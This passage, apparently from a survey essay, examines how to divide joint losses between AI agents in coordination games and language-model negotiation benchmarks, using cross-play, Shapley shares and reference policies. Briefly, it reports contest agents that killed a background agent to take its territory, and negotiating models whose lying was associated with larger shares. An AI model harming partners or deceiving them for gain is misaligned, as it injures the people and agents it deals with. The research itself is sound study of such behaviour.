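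Suppose agent 1 pulls lever 3 and agent 2 pulls lever 7, so they get nothing. If the reference policy is a best reply, either agent could have recovered the full point by switching to the other's lever. If the reference is Other-Play, replacing one agent recovers nothing and replacing both recovers 0.9. Whether one agent could have repaired the loss alone therefore depends on the reference. Other-Play is arguably the fairer one, since a best reply requires knowing which lever a stranger will pull.

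### Two ideas of fairness

The nine levers are equally good for both agents. Coordination is harder when the agents prefer different outcomes, as *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows with a game about choosing a concert.

| | Agent 2 picks Bach | Agent 2 picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

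Both matching outcomes are on the Pareto frontier. Bach gives the higher total payoff (5 versus 4), while Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player (2 versus 1). A coin flip between the two gives the highest product of expected payoffs, which is another reasonable standard of fairness.

Suppose one developer trains a pair of agents to maximise the total payoff and another trains a pair to maximise the smaller payoff. Each pair does perfectly in self-play. But if agent 1 comes from the first pair and agent 2 from the second, they pick different concerts and get nothing. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither agent has anything to gain from this mismatch.

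We can divide the loss with best replies as the reference, but the result depends on how we measure it.

| What the evaluator measures | Loss | Δ1, Δ2 | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Smaller payoff | 2 | 2, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| FLAW | 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |

Agent 2 bears 60% of the loss under the total-payoff measure because it insisted on equality, while agent 1 bears 75% under the smaller-payoff measure because it insisted on the total. An evaluator who picks either measure therefore sides with one of the agents on the question they disagreed about. FLAW splits the loss equally because the game is symmetric once the payoffs are rescaled.

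Stastny and colleagues tested trained agents on repeated versions of four games. Two of these, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. The other two, the concert game and a modified Coin Game, are bargaining problems, with several efficient outcomes that the players rank differently. In the modified Coin Game, players get the highest total payoff by always collecting certain coins together, but this favours one player. A more equal arrangement lets the other player sometimes take a coin alone.

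The experiments used two learning methods. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat learns a cooperative policy for a chosen standard of fairness and punishes partners that depart from it. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) has no stated standard, and its agents take into account how their actions affect what their partner learns. Each pair's score ran from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best possible result under whichever of two standards suited the pair better.

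In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, cross-play was slightly worse than self-play when the agents had the same standard and generally much worse when they had different ones. LOLA agents, which were not given a standard, failed in the concert game because separate runs had settled on different concerts. In the modified Coin Game, they did little worse in cross-play than in self-play because nearly all of them had learned roughly equal outcomes.

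The next table gives the cross-play scores for tit-for-tat agents in the modified Coin Game. "Equality" means maximising the total minus a penalty for unequal rewards, and "either" means the agent accepts both standards.

| | Agent 2: total | Agent 2: equality | Agent 2: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Agent 1: equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agent 1: either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

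The same two standards score 0.12 in one seating and 0.92 in the other, probably because they clash only when the favoured player aims for the total. It then treats its partner's separate coins as cheating and punishes them, as Stastny and colleagues saw some agents do. When the favoured player aims for equality, it is willing to give way, but its partner doesn't ask it to. Researchers often average the two seatings, which would give an unremarkable 0.52 here.

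The loss in the pair that scored 0.12 can't be attributed to either agent alone. Each agent works well with partners that share its standard. Replacing agent 1 with an agent that accepts either standard raises the score to 0.91, and replacing agent 2 instead raises it to 0.69. Replacing both also gives 0.91, so the gains from the two replacements mostly overlap.

### The price of giving way

Accepting either standard can put an agent at a disadvantage. The flexible agents in these experiments check whether a partner is following another acceptable standard before they punish it, and if so they may switch to that standard. A partner that accepts only equality will therefore always get equality from them. In the concert game, a flexible agent 1 would get 2 with such a partner, but it could have got 4 with a partner that gave way.

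Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can remove this problem entirely. Suppose each standard is an equilibrium and each agent insists on the one it prefers. Agent 1 then gets no more than it would by accepting agent 2's standard, because otherwise it would gain by departing from that standard, which would not be an equilibrium. An agent that gives insistent partners more than they would get by accepting its standard, in order to avoid a harmful clash, rewards them for insisting.

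An evaluator who uses a flexible agent as the reference policy will attribute a loss to agents that refuse to give way. A developer who trains an agent to minimise its share of the loss may therefore produce one that stubborn partners can exploit.

### What an extra copy does

An agent's average in a cross-play matrix also depends on which other agents are in the test. The delivery programs A and B lose 8 when paired with each other and nothing when paired with copies of themselves, while any pair that includes C loses 4. If we count self-pairings and add copies of A, the average losses change as follows.

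| Agents in the test | A's average loss | B's average loss | C's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each of A, B and C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two copies of A, one B, one C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Ten copies of A, one B, one C | 1 | 7 | 4 |

A now looks better than B, although no program has changed its behaviour. If A meets B, replacing either one with a copy of the other still recovers the full 8. The averages changed only because A's date format has become more common.

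Real tests have the same problem. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, paired 30 Hanabi agents in all 900 combinations. They measured how often each new partner would have made the same choice as the agent's training partner. This similarity correlated with the cross-play score at 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the training method. An agent's average score therefore depends heavily on how many of its test partners happen to resemble the one it trained with.

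*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) compares four ways of producing training partners. Two agents land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Only one test partner, in the last group, had taken part in training.

| Training partners | Score with partners of the same kind | Score with the three other kinds |
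|---|---|---|
| Agents with human-like delays and limited perception | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| A population of agents trained against each other | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Self-play agents at several skill levels | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| A single partner that learned at the same time | 242.7 | 222.7 |

The method that ranks last in the left column ranks first in the right column. But neither column is a fair ranking, because the delayed partners were the hardest for every agent, and the right column excludes them only in the first row. When Simmons and colleagues compared methods on partners that neither had trained with, the method in the first row did about as well as the next two.

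### Weighting and selecting partners

One remedy for duplicates is to weight partners unequally. David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2018, called Nash averaging, for competitive games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It uses a hypothetical game in which two players each pick an agent to compete for them. An agent's weight is how often the players would pick it in equilibrium, and its score is its average result against the weighted mix. In rock-paper-scissors, adding a second copy of rock would raise paper's simple average and lower that of scissors. With Nash averaging, the two rocks share the weight of one, and every agent still scores zero.

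Cooperative games have no opposing interests to determine the weights. Two players who wanted a low joint loss could both pick delivery program A or both pick B, and the one they picked would look perfect. Balduzzi and colleagues also developed a version for testing agents on tasks, in which an opponent picks the tasks that agents find hardest. If we treat partners as tasks, the copies of A together get the same weight as B, and all three programs score 4 however many copies there are. But if the partners included a saboteur that made every agent lose 20, the opponent would give it all the weight, and every agent would tie.

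In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues select the partners instead. They train many candidates, each with its own rewards or penalties for particular game events. The candidates also keep the game's ordinary reward, so they have no reason to sabotage the game. For each candidate, they train another agent to do as well as possible with that partner, which gives an approximate best response. They then choose a set of partners whose best responses differ as much as possible.

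They measure this diversity with the determinant of a table of similarities between the best responses. For two responses with similarity s, where each has similarity 1 with itself, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 1 if the responses have nothing in common and 0 if they are identical. The determinant of the whole set is zero if any two partners have the same best response, whether the partners are duplicates or behave differently.

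Wang and colleagues also divide an agent's payoff with each partner by the best response's payoff with that partner. If an agent gets 30 where the best response gets 40, it scores 0.75. The missing 0.25 is the agent's unilateral repair, 10, divided by the achievable 40. This avoids penalising an agent for a weak partner, but, like unilateral repair itself, it finds no fault with an agent when the pair could have done better only if both agents had changed.

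The method requires a lot of training, because every candidate needs its own best response. If that response is poor, the agents under test look better than they are. Researchers also have to choose the rewarded events by hand, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to cover everything real partners might do.

### Partners that can adapt

A partner that always behaves the same way can't show whether an agent would take the lead when it should. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) therefore build their partner sets in levels. Partners at the lowest level follow one fixed convention, while those at the next level can adapt, but only to a limited set of conventions. The agent under test trains with both levels and has to find out what each partner can do.

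The researchers divide each score by the best result possible with that partner. The next table gives the percentages for a game in which players must choose matching actions and some matches score higher than others.

| Training method | Fixed partners | Adaptable partners | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to fixed partners | 47.8 | 65.4 | 70.6 |
| SyKLRBR, an earlier method with levels | 41.7 | 59.1 | 91.7 |
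| ConventionPlay | 59.7 | 75.2 | 60.4 |

SyKLRBR is easily the best in self-play and the worst with the other partners. ConventionPlay is the reverse. It may do worst in self-play because two agents that both try to lead interfere with each other. When all the matches gave the same reward, ConventionPlay's advantage with unfamiliar partners mostly disappeared.

The levels are useful for attribution because, when a pair settles on a poor convention, they show whether the partner could have followed a better one. A record of the game may not show this. If the partner could have, the agent under test missed a chance by not trying the better convention; otherwise, the agent could have done nothing about it.

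### How different the training runs need to be

Researchers usually produce cross-play partners by rerunning the same code with new seeds. This may be too easy a test, because real partners will come from different developers. Hu and colleagues also varied the network design, and their SAD agents averaged 2.52 in cross-play. Yu and colleagues reported 14.12 for SAD agents that differed only in seed, although other differences between the studies may have contributed to the gap.

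In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) compared cross-play within and between 22 implementations of Other-Play, which varied in details such as network type, initial settings and learning-rate schedule. They trained each implementation with eight seeds on Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Pairs from the same implementation averaged 4.89 in cross-play, and pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

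This supports the usual shortcut, but only for Other-Play in one game. Other-Play is designed to stop agents from learning arbitrary conventions, so methods without that safeguard may well do worse. Wolski and colleagues also dropped 11 of the 22 implementations for doing poorly in self-play. One team wrote all the variants, and independent teams might misread a method's description in ways that one team would not think to try. A broader test would take a lot of computing time, since a single training run took up to nine hours on a graphics processor.

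### Whether the rankings hold with people

Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely check whether cross-play rankings predict results with human partners. The evidence so far is encouraging but thin.

Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play Hanabi with two agents. People averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons with the same deck and tied in two. The two agents ranked in the same order in cross-play, but there the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seeds, more than twice its score with people.

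Wang and colleagues compared rankings of five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens, where two players cook soup together. A correlation of 1 means the ranking matched the one obtained with human partners.

| Test partners | Smaller kitchen | Larger kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Partners selected by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Agents trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

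In the larger kitchen, the methods that ranked first and fourth with people traded places when their partners were self-play agents. Choosing partners carefully seems to help a great deal, but with only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.9. Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 people play with agents from all four of their training methods, which should be a much better test.

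### Joining a group that already cooperates

Some newcomers join a group whose members already work well together. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that starts working with a hospital's surgeons. Two surgeons who have never met can still operate together efficiently because they learned similar conventions.

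The paper assumes that each member of such a group is consistent, meaning that with any partner it does about as well as it could have done with the best single action in hindsight. It also assumes that any two members are compatible, meaning that together they do about as well as in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. Each member also has a private type, such as experienced or inexperienced, which determines its preferences.

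Members of a group may reveal their types to each other through a handshake, a series of opening moves that outsiders don't understand. Suppose a partner gets 4 if a newcomer picks the right action for the partner's type and 2 if it picks the wrong one. A newcomer that can't tell which of two types it has met will be wrong half the time, so its partner gets 3 on average instead of 4. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that no policy can reliably cooperate with every group of this kind without information about the group.

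Records of members dealing with each other can help the newcomer, but it may need a huge number of them. In one of the paper's constructions, each member opens with a random sequence of actions and then expects one particular reply. With ten possible actions and six steps, there are a million sequences, and the loss the paper proves unavoidable doesn't begin to shrink until the newcomer has about that many records.

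Whether such a failure should count against the newcomer depends on what information it could have had. A best reply to the actual partner would include the correct handshake, so by that standard the newcomer could have avoided the whole loss, even though it lacked the information to do so. If the newcomer is instead compared with the best policy given the information it had, none of the loss is attributed to a newcomer with no information about the group.

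A newcomer with enough records is more responsible for a poor result. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe a policy that imitates the group's members only until it has learned what it needs about its partner, then commits to a fixed way of playing. A consistent partner will adapt to this, so the newcomer needs only enough records to imitate the opening, not the whole interaction. If the newcomer does worse than this policy would have done with the same records, we can fairly attribute the difference to the newcomer.

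The group's members may also be partly responsible for the loss. In the construction with the random sequences, members are compatible but not consistent, and each one's payoff depends only on its own actions. A member that gets the wrong reply switches to an action that gives it zero payoff for the rest of the game. The paper's measure, altruistic regret, counts this as the newcomer's failure to protect its partner. But most of that loss should surely be attributed to the member, because it could have kept its payoff by choosing any other action and needed no secret knowledge to do so.

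### Success at the partners' expense

The 2023 Melting Pot contest tested newcomers on a larger scale. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that teams trained agents for four game worlds with 7 to 16 players. The organisers then mixed these agents with unfamiliar background agents in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. In some scenarios, the entrants were visitors in a group of mostly background agents, while in others they were the majority and had to accommodate a few visitors.

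The organisers ranked the teams by the average return of their submitted agents. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best existing baseline, and the winner used hand-written rules instead of a trained policy.

Many high-scoring teams did poorly when the organisers judged them by the background agents' returns. The winning rules included a way to tell a team's own agents from the background agents. In one recorded game, two submitted agents killed the only background agent and then shared its territory.

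In Social Relations Model terms, the contest rewarded an agent for its effect on its own side's results but not for its effect on its partners. An entry could therefore win by taking from others, or even by making the whole group worse off. Trivedi and colleagues recommend that future contests also measure how entries affect the background agents.

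## Language-model negotiators with swapped or scripted partners

Three large studies from 2026 tested language models as negotiators. One used a scripted partner, one swapped models between the buyer's and seller's seats, and one ran a round robin. Like the Melting Pot organisers, the researchers mostly looked at what each agent got for itself, so we have to infer much of the evidence about joint losses from figures they published for other purposes. Newer versions have since replaced most of the models, so the results are more useful for judging the methods than for choosing a model.

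### A partner whose rule the evaluator knows

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which a language model negotiates a single price with a simulated buyer or seller. The evaluator knows the partner's price limit, urgency, stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) and the formula that produces its moves. The model under test receives only prices and messages. Another language model puts the partner's moves into words but cannot change them.

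Suppose the partner is a seller that last asked for 100 and will not go below 60. Its next offer closes some fraction of the remaining gap of 40, so a fraction of 0.2 gives a price of 92, plus or minus random noise. The fraction is larger if the partner is urgent or conciliatory and smaller if the agent has just made a big concession. The partner may accept any offer within its limit, and is more likely to if the offer is generous or the deadline is near. It can walk away only after a grace period, and only from an offer beyond its limit.

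Six families of partner use this formula with different settings.

| Family | What its prices mainly depend on | Its wording |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Its hidden limit, urgency and stance | Reveals its stance |
| Taciturn | Its hidden limit, urgency and stance | Reveals nothing |
| Expressive | The agent's recent concessions | Reveals its stance |
| Strategic | The agent's recent concessions | Reveals nothing |
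| Stochastic | A mixture, with a lot of noise | Weak and noisy hints |
| Adversarial | The agent's recent concessions, which it exploits | Applies pressure |

Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 episodes, with the same limits and random draws. Any difference between their results therefore comes from the models, as with PISA's scripted partners.

In 1,200 of the episodes, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so a deal was possible. In these episodes, as in the sofa example, the pair lost surplus only if it failed to reach a deal. We can use the published deal rates to work out where the surplus went on average.

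| Agent | Kept by the agent | Went to the partner | Lost in missed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 29.9% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 26.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 33.3% | 47.8% |
| Fixed rule | 38.7% | 61.2% | 0.1% |

The benchmark's main score measures what the agent kept, and it is a poor guide to joint losses. GLM-5.1 ranks second of the 13 models on that score but twelfth on missed deals, while Doubao ranks twelfth on the score and first on missed deals. The Concordia contest used a collective score, so an entry could not do better just by taking a larger share from its partners.

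Because the partner is fixed, the last column also gives unilateral repairs. With Doubao as the reference policy, replacing GLM-5.1 recovers 4.8 points of the surplus and replacing GPT-4o-mini recovers 47.7. The fixed rule would do equally well as a reference. It moves 30% of the way to its own limit with every offer, and it avoids missed deals by letting the partner take most of the surplus. An evaluator who trained an agent only to avoid joint losses might well get a similar rule.

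The evaluator never replaces the scripted partner with a better one, so we cannot tell how much of the loss a different partner would have prevented. Some of the loss may also be unavoidable, because the Pareto frontier may be unreachable under any policy when partners have private information.

### Why an agent fell short

Knowing the partner's formula allows the evaluator to look for the cause of a poor result inside the agent. Zhang and colleagues compare four results on the same episodes:

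- the model's ordinary result;
- its result when the evaluator tells it, in each round, the correct probabilities for the partner's limit, urgency and stance;
- its result when the evaluator tells it the partner's actual limit, urgency and stance;
- the result of a reference policy that they calculate from the partner's formula.

The model's gain from being told the probabilities measures the loss from poor inference, and its further gain from being told the truth measures the loss from uncertainty. The remaining gap is a failure of control, meaning that the model had the information but did not act well on it. The three parts add up to the whole gap between the model and the reference policy.

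| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the correct probabilities than without them, and hardly better when it knew the truth. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the reference policy once it knew the truth, which is possible because the reference policy has to work from probabilities. A large uncertainty part does not excuse the agent, because the reference policy faced the same uncertainty and handled it better.

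This diagnosis is useful, but for most of the models it explains a shortfall in the agent's own payoff rather than a joint loss. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 0.7% of the surplus in missed deals, so nearly all the surplus it failed to get went to its partner. GPT-4o-mini missed almost half of the possible deals, so for that model the result is relevant to the joint loss. Giving it better information about its partners would probably not recover many of those deals.

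All 13 models kept less of the surplus when the partner's wording revealed its stance than when it revealed nothing. The difference ranged from 0.9 points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues think friendly wording led the models to concede too much and pressure made them brittle.

Even so, each model bargained in much the same style with all six families, and results differed much more between models than between families for the same model. This suggests large individual effects and small pair effects. However, the six families are settings of a single formula, and partners from different developers would probably vary more. The ranking of models changed little when the researchers replaced the invented prices with price histories for products sold on Amazon, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across 11 models.

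### More than one way to lose surplus

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives agents more ways to fail. A seller that makes a product for $30 a unit negotiates with a buyer that will resell it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations.

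The payment only moves money between the two sides, but the quantity changes their joint profit. With high demand, the best order is 80 units, which gives an expected joint profit of about $2,161. An order of 60 units gives about $1,795, which is $366 less whatever the payment. This mistake is likely because 60 is the natural guess for a seller that doesn't know which kind of buyer it faces. Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average.

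In 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, the pairs captured 95.4% of the available joint profit. The next table breaks down the rest by cause, in percentage points. "Baseline" means each company's older or smaller model.

| Models | Failed deals | Contracts unprofitable for one side | Other poor terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Mid-tier | 0.14 | 0.02 | 3.43 | 3.59 |
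| Baseline | 3.19 | 1.65 | 4.13 | 8.98 |
| All | 1.11 | 0.56 | 2.89 | 4.56 |

The baseline models signed an unprofitable contract in 19.2% of their agreements, yet those contracts account for only 1.65 points of loss. One of Liang and Xu's examples shows how this can happen. A buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units, which would bring in only $2,161. The buyer would lose $239 and the seller would make $1,200. Together they would make $961, the most any contract can produce when demand is low, so the lost surplus Δ is zero even though the buyer would have done better to walk away. An evaluator who only divides Δ between the agents will miss this mistake.

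Liang and Xu also told the agents that profits shrink with every round. If an agent's discount factor is 0.9, a profit of $100 is worth $90 to it in the second round and $81 in the third. The pairs took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game's theoretical equilibrium. Counting delay, they captured only 66.2% of the available profit. Delay accounted for about 29 points of the loss, more than six times as much as the other causes combined.

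That figure depends heavily on the discount factors, which the researchers chose. They describe the discounting as a stress test, since a round between two programs takes seconds. When the two factors differ, the figure also depends on how the buyer and seller split the money. In the third round, a dollar is worth 16 cents to a buyer with a factor of 0.4 and 81 cents to a seller with a factor of 0.9, so the measured loss is smaller if the seller gets more.

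### Replacing a weaker model with a stronger one

Liang and Xu also paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, in both roles. Together with each model's negotiations against itself, these pairings give the four payoffs needed for unilateral repairs and Shapley shares. Each row covers 240 negotiations, all of which ended in a deal.

| Seller | Buyer | Joint profit captured | Counting delay | Rounds |
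|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 94.0% | 71.7% | 2.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 96.6% | 74.7% | 2.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 97.0% | 81.5% | 2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 2.68 |

Suppose we want to divide the loss of the two GPT-5-minis, with GPT-5.2 as the reference policy.

| | Replace the seller | Replace the buyer | Replace both | I | Shapley shares (seller, buyer) |
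|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring delay | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 | −1.4 | 1.9, 2.3 |
| Counting delay | 3.0 | 9.8 | 5.2 | −7.6 | −0.8, 6.0 |

The pair lost 6.0 points in total. Two copies of GPT-5.2 would have lost 1.8 points, so using them as the reference leaves that amount unassigned. If we ignore delay, the seller and the buyer are about equally responsible for the remaining 4.2 points.

Liang and Xu's results give no good evidence that the two repairs overlap, although the interaction term of −1.4 suggests a small overlap. Mixed pairs captured 96.8% on average and same-model pairs 96.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.284). That difference of 0.7 is half the interaction term with the sign reversed, so comparing the two kinds of pair in effect tests the interaction term.

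When we count delay, the seller's share is negative, so upgrading the seller lowers the captured profit on average. Upgrading it helps if the buyer is still GPT-5-mini. But if the buyer is already GPT-5.2, upgrading the seller as well lowers the captured profit from 81.5% to 76.9%. GPT-5.2 tends to hold out for a better price when it sells, which earns it more money but prolongs the negotiation, and the delay reduces the pair's total profit.

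Another problem with treating these upgrades as repairs is that each one made the unchanged agent worse off, even though joint profit rose. Replacing only the buyer raised the buyer's average profit from $655 to $824 and lowered the seller's from $777 to $680. Replacing only the seller raised the seller's profit to $931 and lowered the buyer's to $562. If the buyer and seller were separate firms, both would benefit from an upgrade only if the upgraded firm paid the other enough to cover its loss.

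### Two good models that make a poor pair

Liang and Xu's other mixed pairs matched flagship models from different companies. Including the results for each model paired with itself gives a complete table of sellers and buyers. Each entry is the percentage of the available joint profit that the pair lost, ignoring delay.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
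| GPT-5.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8.1 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst pair is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max selling to GPT-5.2. Liang and Xu attribute the poor result to Qwen's selling, because Qwen also did badly selling to Gemini, while the other two sellers did well with every buyer. But Qwen lost only 1.3% when it sold to a copy of itself, so its selling cannot be the whole explanation.

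Whether we agree with them depends on the reference policy. We can replace either agent with Gemini or with a copy of its partner.

| Reference policy | Replace the seller (Qwen) | Replace the buyer (GPT-5.2) | Replace both | I | Shapley shares (seller, buyer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro in either seat | 6.0 | 2.1 | 7.9 | −0.2 | 5.9, 2.0 |
| A copy of the partner | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.5 | −6.6 | 3.0, 3.5 |

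With Gemini as the reference, Qwen is responsible for three quarters of the loss that disappears when we replace both agents, which supports Liang and Xu. With copies as the reference, replacing either agent alone removes almost all of the loss, and GPT-5.2 is responsible for a slightly larger share. The delivery programs A and B showed the same pattern.

A firm that can buy any model should probably use Gemini as its reference, because Gemini's results show what a good alternative would have achieved. A copy of the partner is the better reference for a firm that only wants its agent to match its partner's behavior.

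From the same table, we can also separate individual effects from pair effects in a joint loss, which the studies of people did not do. For Qwen selling to GPT-5.2, adding the overall average and the two individual effects gives a predicted loss of 2.5 + 2.6 + 1.5 = 6.6. The actual loss is 8.1, so the pair effect is 1.5. For Qwen selling to itself, the predicted loss is 3.9 and the actual loss is 1.3, so the pair effect is −2.6.

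Across the nine averages, differences between sellers account for 53% of the variation and differences between buyers for 19%. The other 27% comes from pair effects and the error that remains after averaging over 240 negotiations. Three models are far too few to generalize to other negotiators, and one unusual seller produces most of the variation. Individual effects also depend on the role. Qwen is the worst of the three sellers and the best of the three buyers, which a single score for Qwen would not show.

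Accounting for delay changes the comparison again. Qwen sold to GPT-5.2 in 2.24 rounds on average but took 3.75 to sell to a copy of itself. The pair with the worst contracts was among the quickest to agree. With delay counted, Qwen and GPT-5.2 captured 73.9% of the profit, while two copies of Qwen captured only 50.8%.

### Dividing variance and dividing a loss

Liang and Xu use the Shapley value for another purpose, to measure how much of the variation in efficiency across negotiations each feature of their experiment explains. Here a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to a statistical prediction. The model's capability tier accounts for 66% of the explained variation, the buyer's demand for 27%, the discount factors for 7%, and who made the first offer for none.

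These percentages are shares of the explained variation, not of a loss. The four features together explain only 7.1% of the total variation, so capability explains about 5% of the total. The calculation also leaves out failed deals and contracts that were unprofitable for one side. Most importantly, it uses negotiations in which the buyer and the seller were the same model, so it cannot distinguish between the two agents. Distinguishing between them requires the mixed pairs.

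The discount factors are much more important for the division of the profit, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. The researchers set them in the agents' instructions. A negotiating agent consists of a model and its instructions, and an evaluator can replace either. For example, GPT-5-mini did better as a buyer when its instructions understated its patience. With a true discount factor of 0.9, it earned about 234 more on average when told it was 0.7.

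Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues studied instructions on a much larger scale. According to Liang and Xu, Vaccaro's team ran an open competition with 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations between language-model agents, and found that the strategy in the instructions was a central influence on the results. Linguistic warmth also affected outcomes in the open-ended conversations. A developer whose agent does badly should therefore try the same model with new instructions before blaming it.

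### A round robin that ranks by share

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) come closest to the round robins that psychologists use. They adapted negotiation exercises from a business school's MBA courses and ran them with 13 models. Some exercises involve only a price, while others cover several issues, such as the salary, start date and location in a job offer, so the agents can create value by conceding on the issues that matter less to them.

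They measured joint surplus directly in one job-offer exercise, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself 20 times. A score of 1 is the best joint surplus available. Pairs of MBA students averaged 0.874, and GPT-5 averaged 0.960. These averages include only runs with a verified agreement, meaning both sides recorded the same deal. In the last column, we count the other runs as zero.

| Model | Verified agreements (of 20) | Joint surplus in those | Counting the rest as zero |
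|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 0.960 | 0.912 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 20 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Grok-4 | 18 | 0.943 | 0.849 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash with planning aids | 12 | 0.860 | 0.516 |

The planning aids are extra steps in which the model privately summarises the other side's priorities and plans its next message. Gemini-2.5-Flash seems to do much better with them if we count only its agreements, but much worse if we count the other runs as failures. The true effect is probably somewhere in between, because some unverified runs may have been deals that an agent recorded incorrectly.

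Self-play cannot divide these losses between the agents, since both are the same model. That requires results from negotiations between different models, which Zhu and colleagues use to rank models by their share of the joint surplus. They estimate a skill score for each model, and the difference between two models' scores, adjusted for role and speaking order, predicts how they will split the surplus. GPT-5 ranks first overall, and its score implies that it would take about 56% of the surplus against Gemini-2.5-Flash in an evenly balanced exercise.

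An agent's share of the surplus doesn't measure how much surplus the pair obtained. If the best joint surplus is 100, agents that get 50 each and agents that get 40 each all have shares of one half, although the second pair lost 20. An agent could rise in the ranking by wasting surplus if its partner lost more.

Claude Opus 4.5 ranked very differently on the two measures. Without planning aids, it came first when different models negotiated over several issues, although its lead over the next few was small. In self-play, its joint surplus was significantly below the students' and ranked eleventh of the 13 models. The exercises were different, so we can't be sure that it also wasted surplus with other models, but the ranking could not have shown such waste.

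Ranking by share also rewards some behaviour that other agents would want to avoid. In deals over several issues, telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a share about 3.2 points higher. Models whose behaviour would earn them a better reputation tended to get smaller shares.

For negotiations between different models, the only published evidence of joint losses is how often each model reached a deal. Without planning aids, the models failed to agree in about 8% of negotiations on average, compared with 21.1% for Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 and 15.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. After the usual correction for round robins, which is small with 13 models, the individual effects are about 14.5 percentage points for ERNIE and 8.6 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

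Without pair effects, those two models would fail to agree with each other about 31% of the time. A much higher or lower rate would suggest a pair effect, but Zhu and colleagues report deal rates by model, not by pair. Deal rates also don't measure the surplus that agents waste in the deals they reach, which is the main loss among the stronger models in Liang and Xu's experiments.

We would need the average joint surplus for every pair of models in each role. Zhu and colleagues recorded joint surplus and have released a dataset, so someone could probably compile those averages without new negotiations. Each pair negotiated every exercise six times in each arrangement of roles, which would help to separate pair effects from luck.

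## Removal tests and transcript analysis in teams of language-model agents

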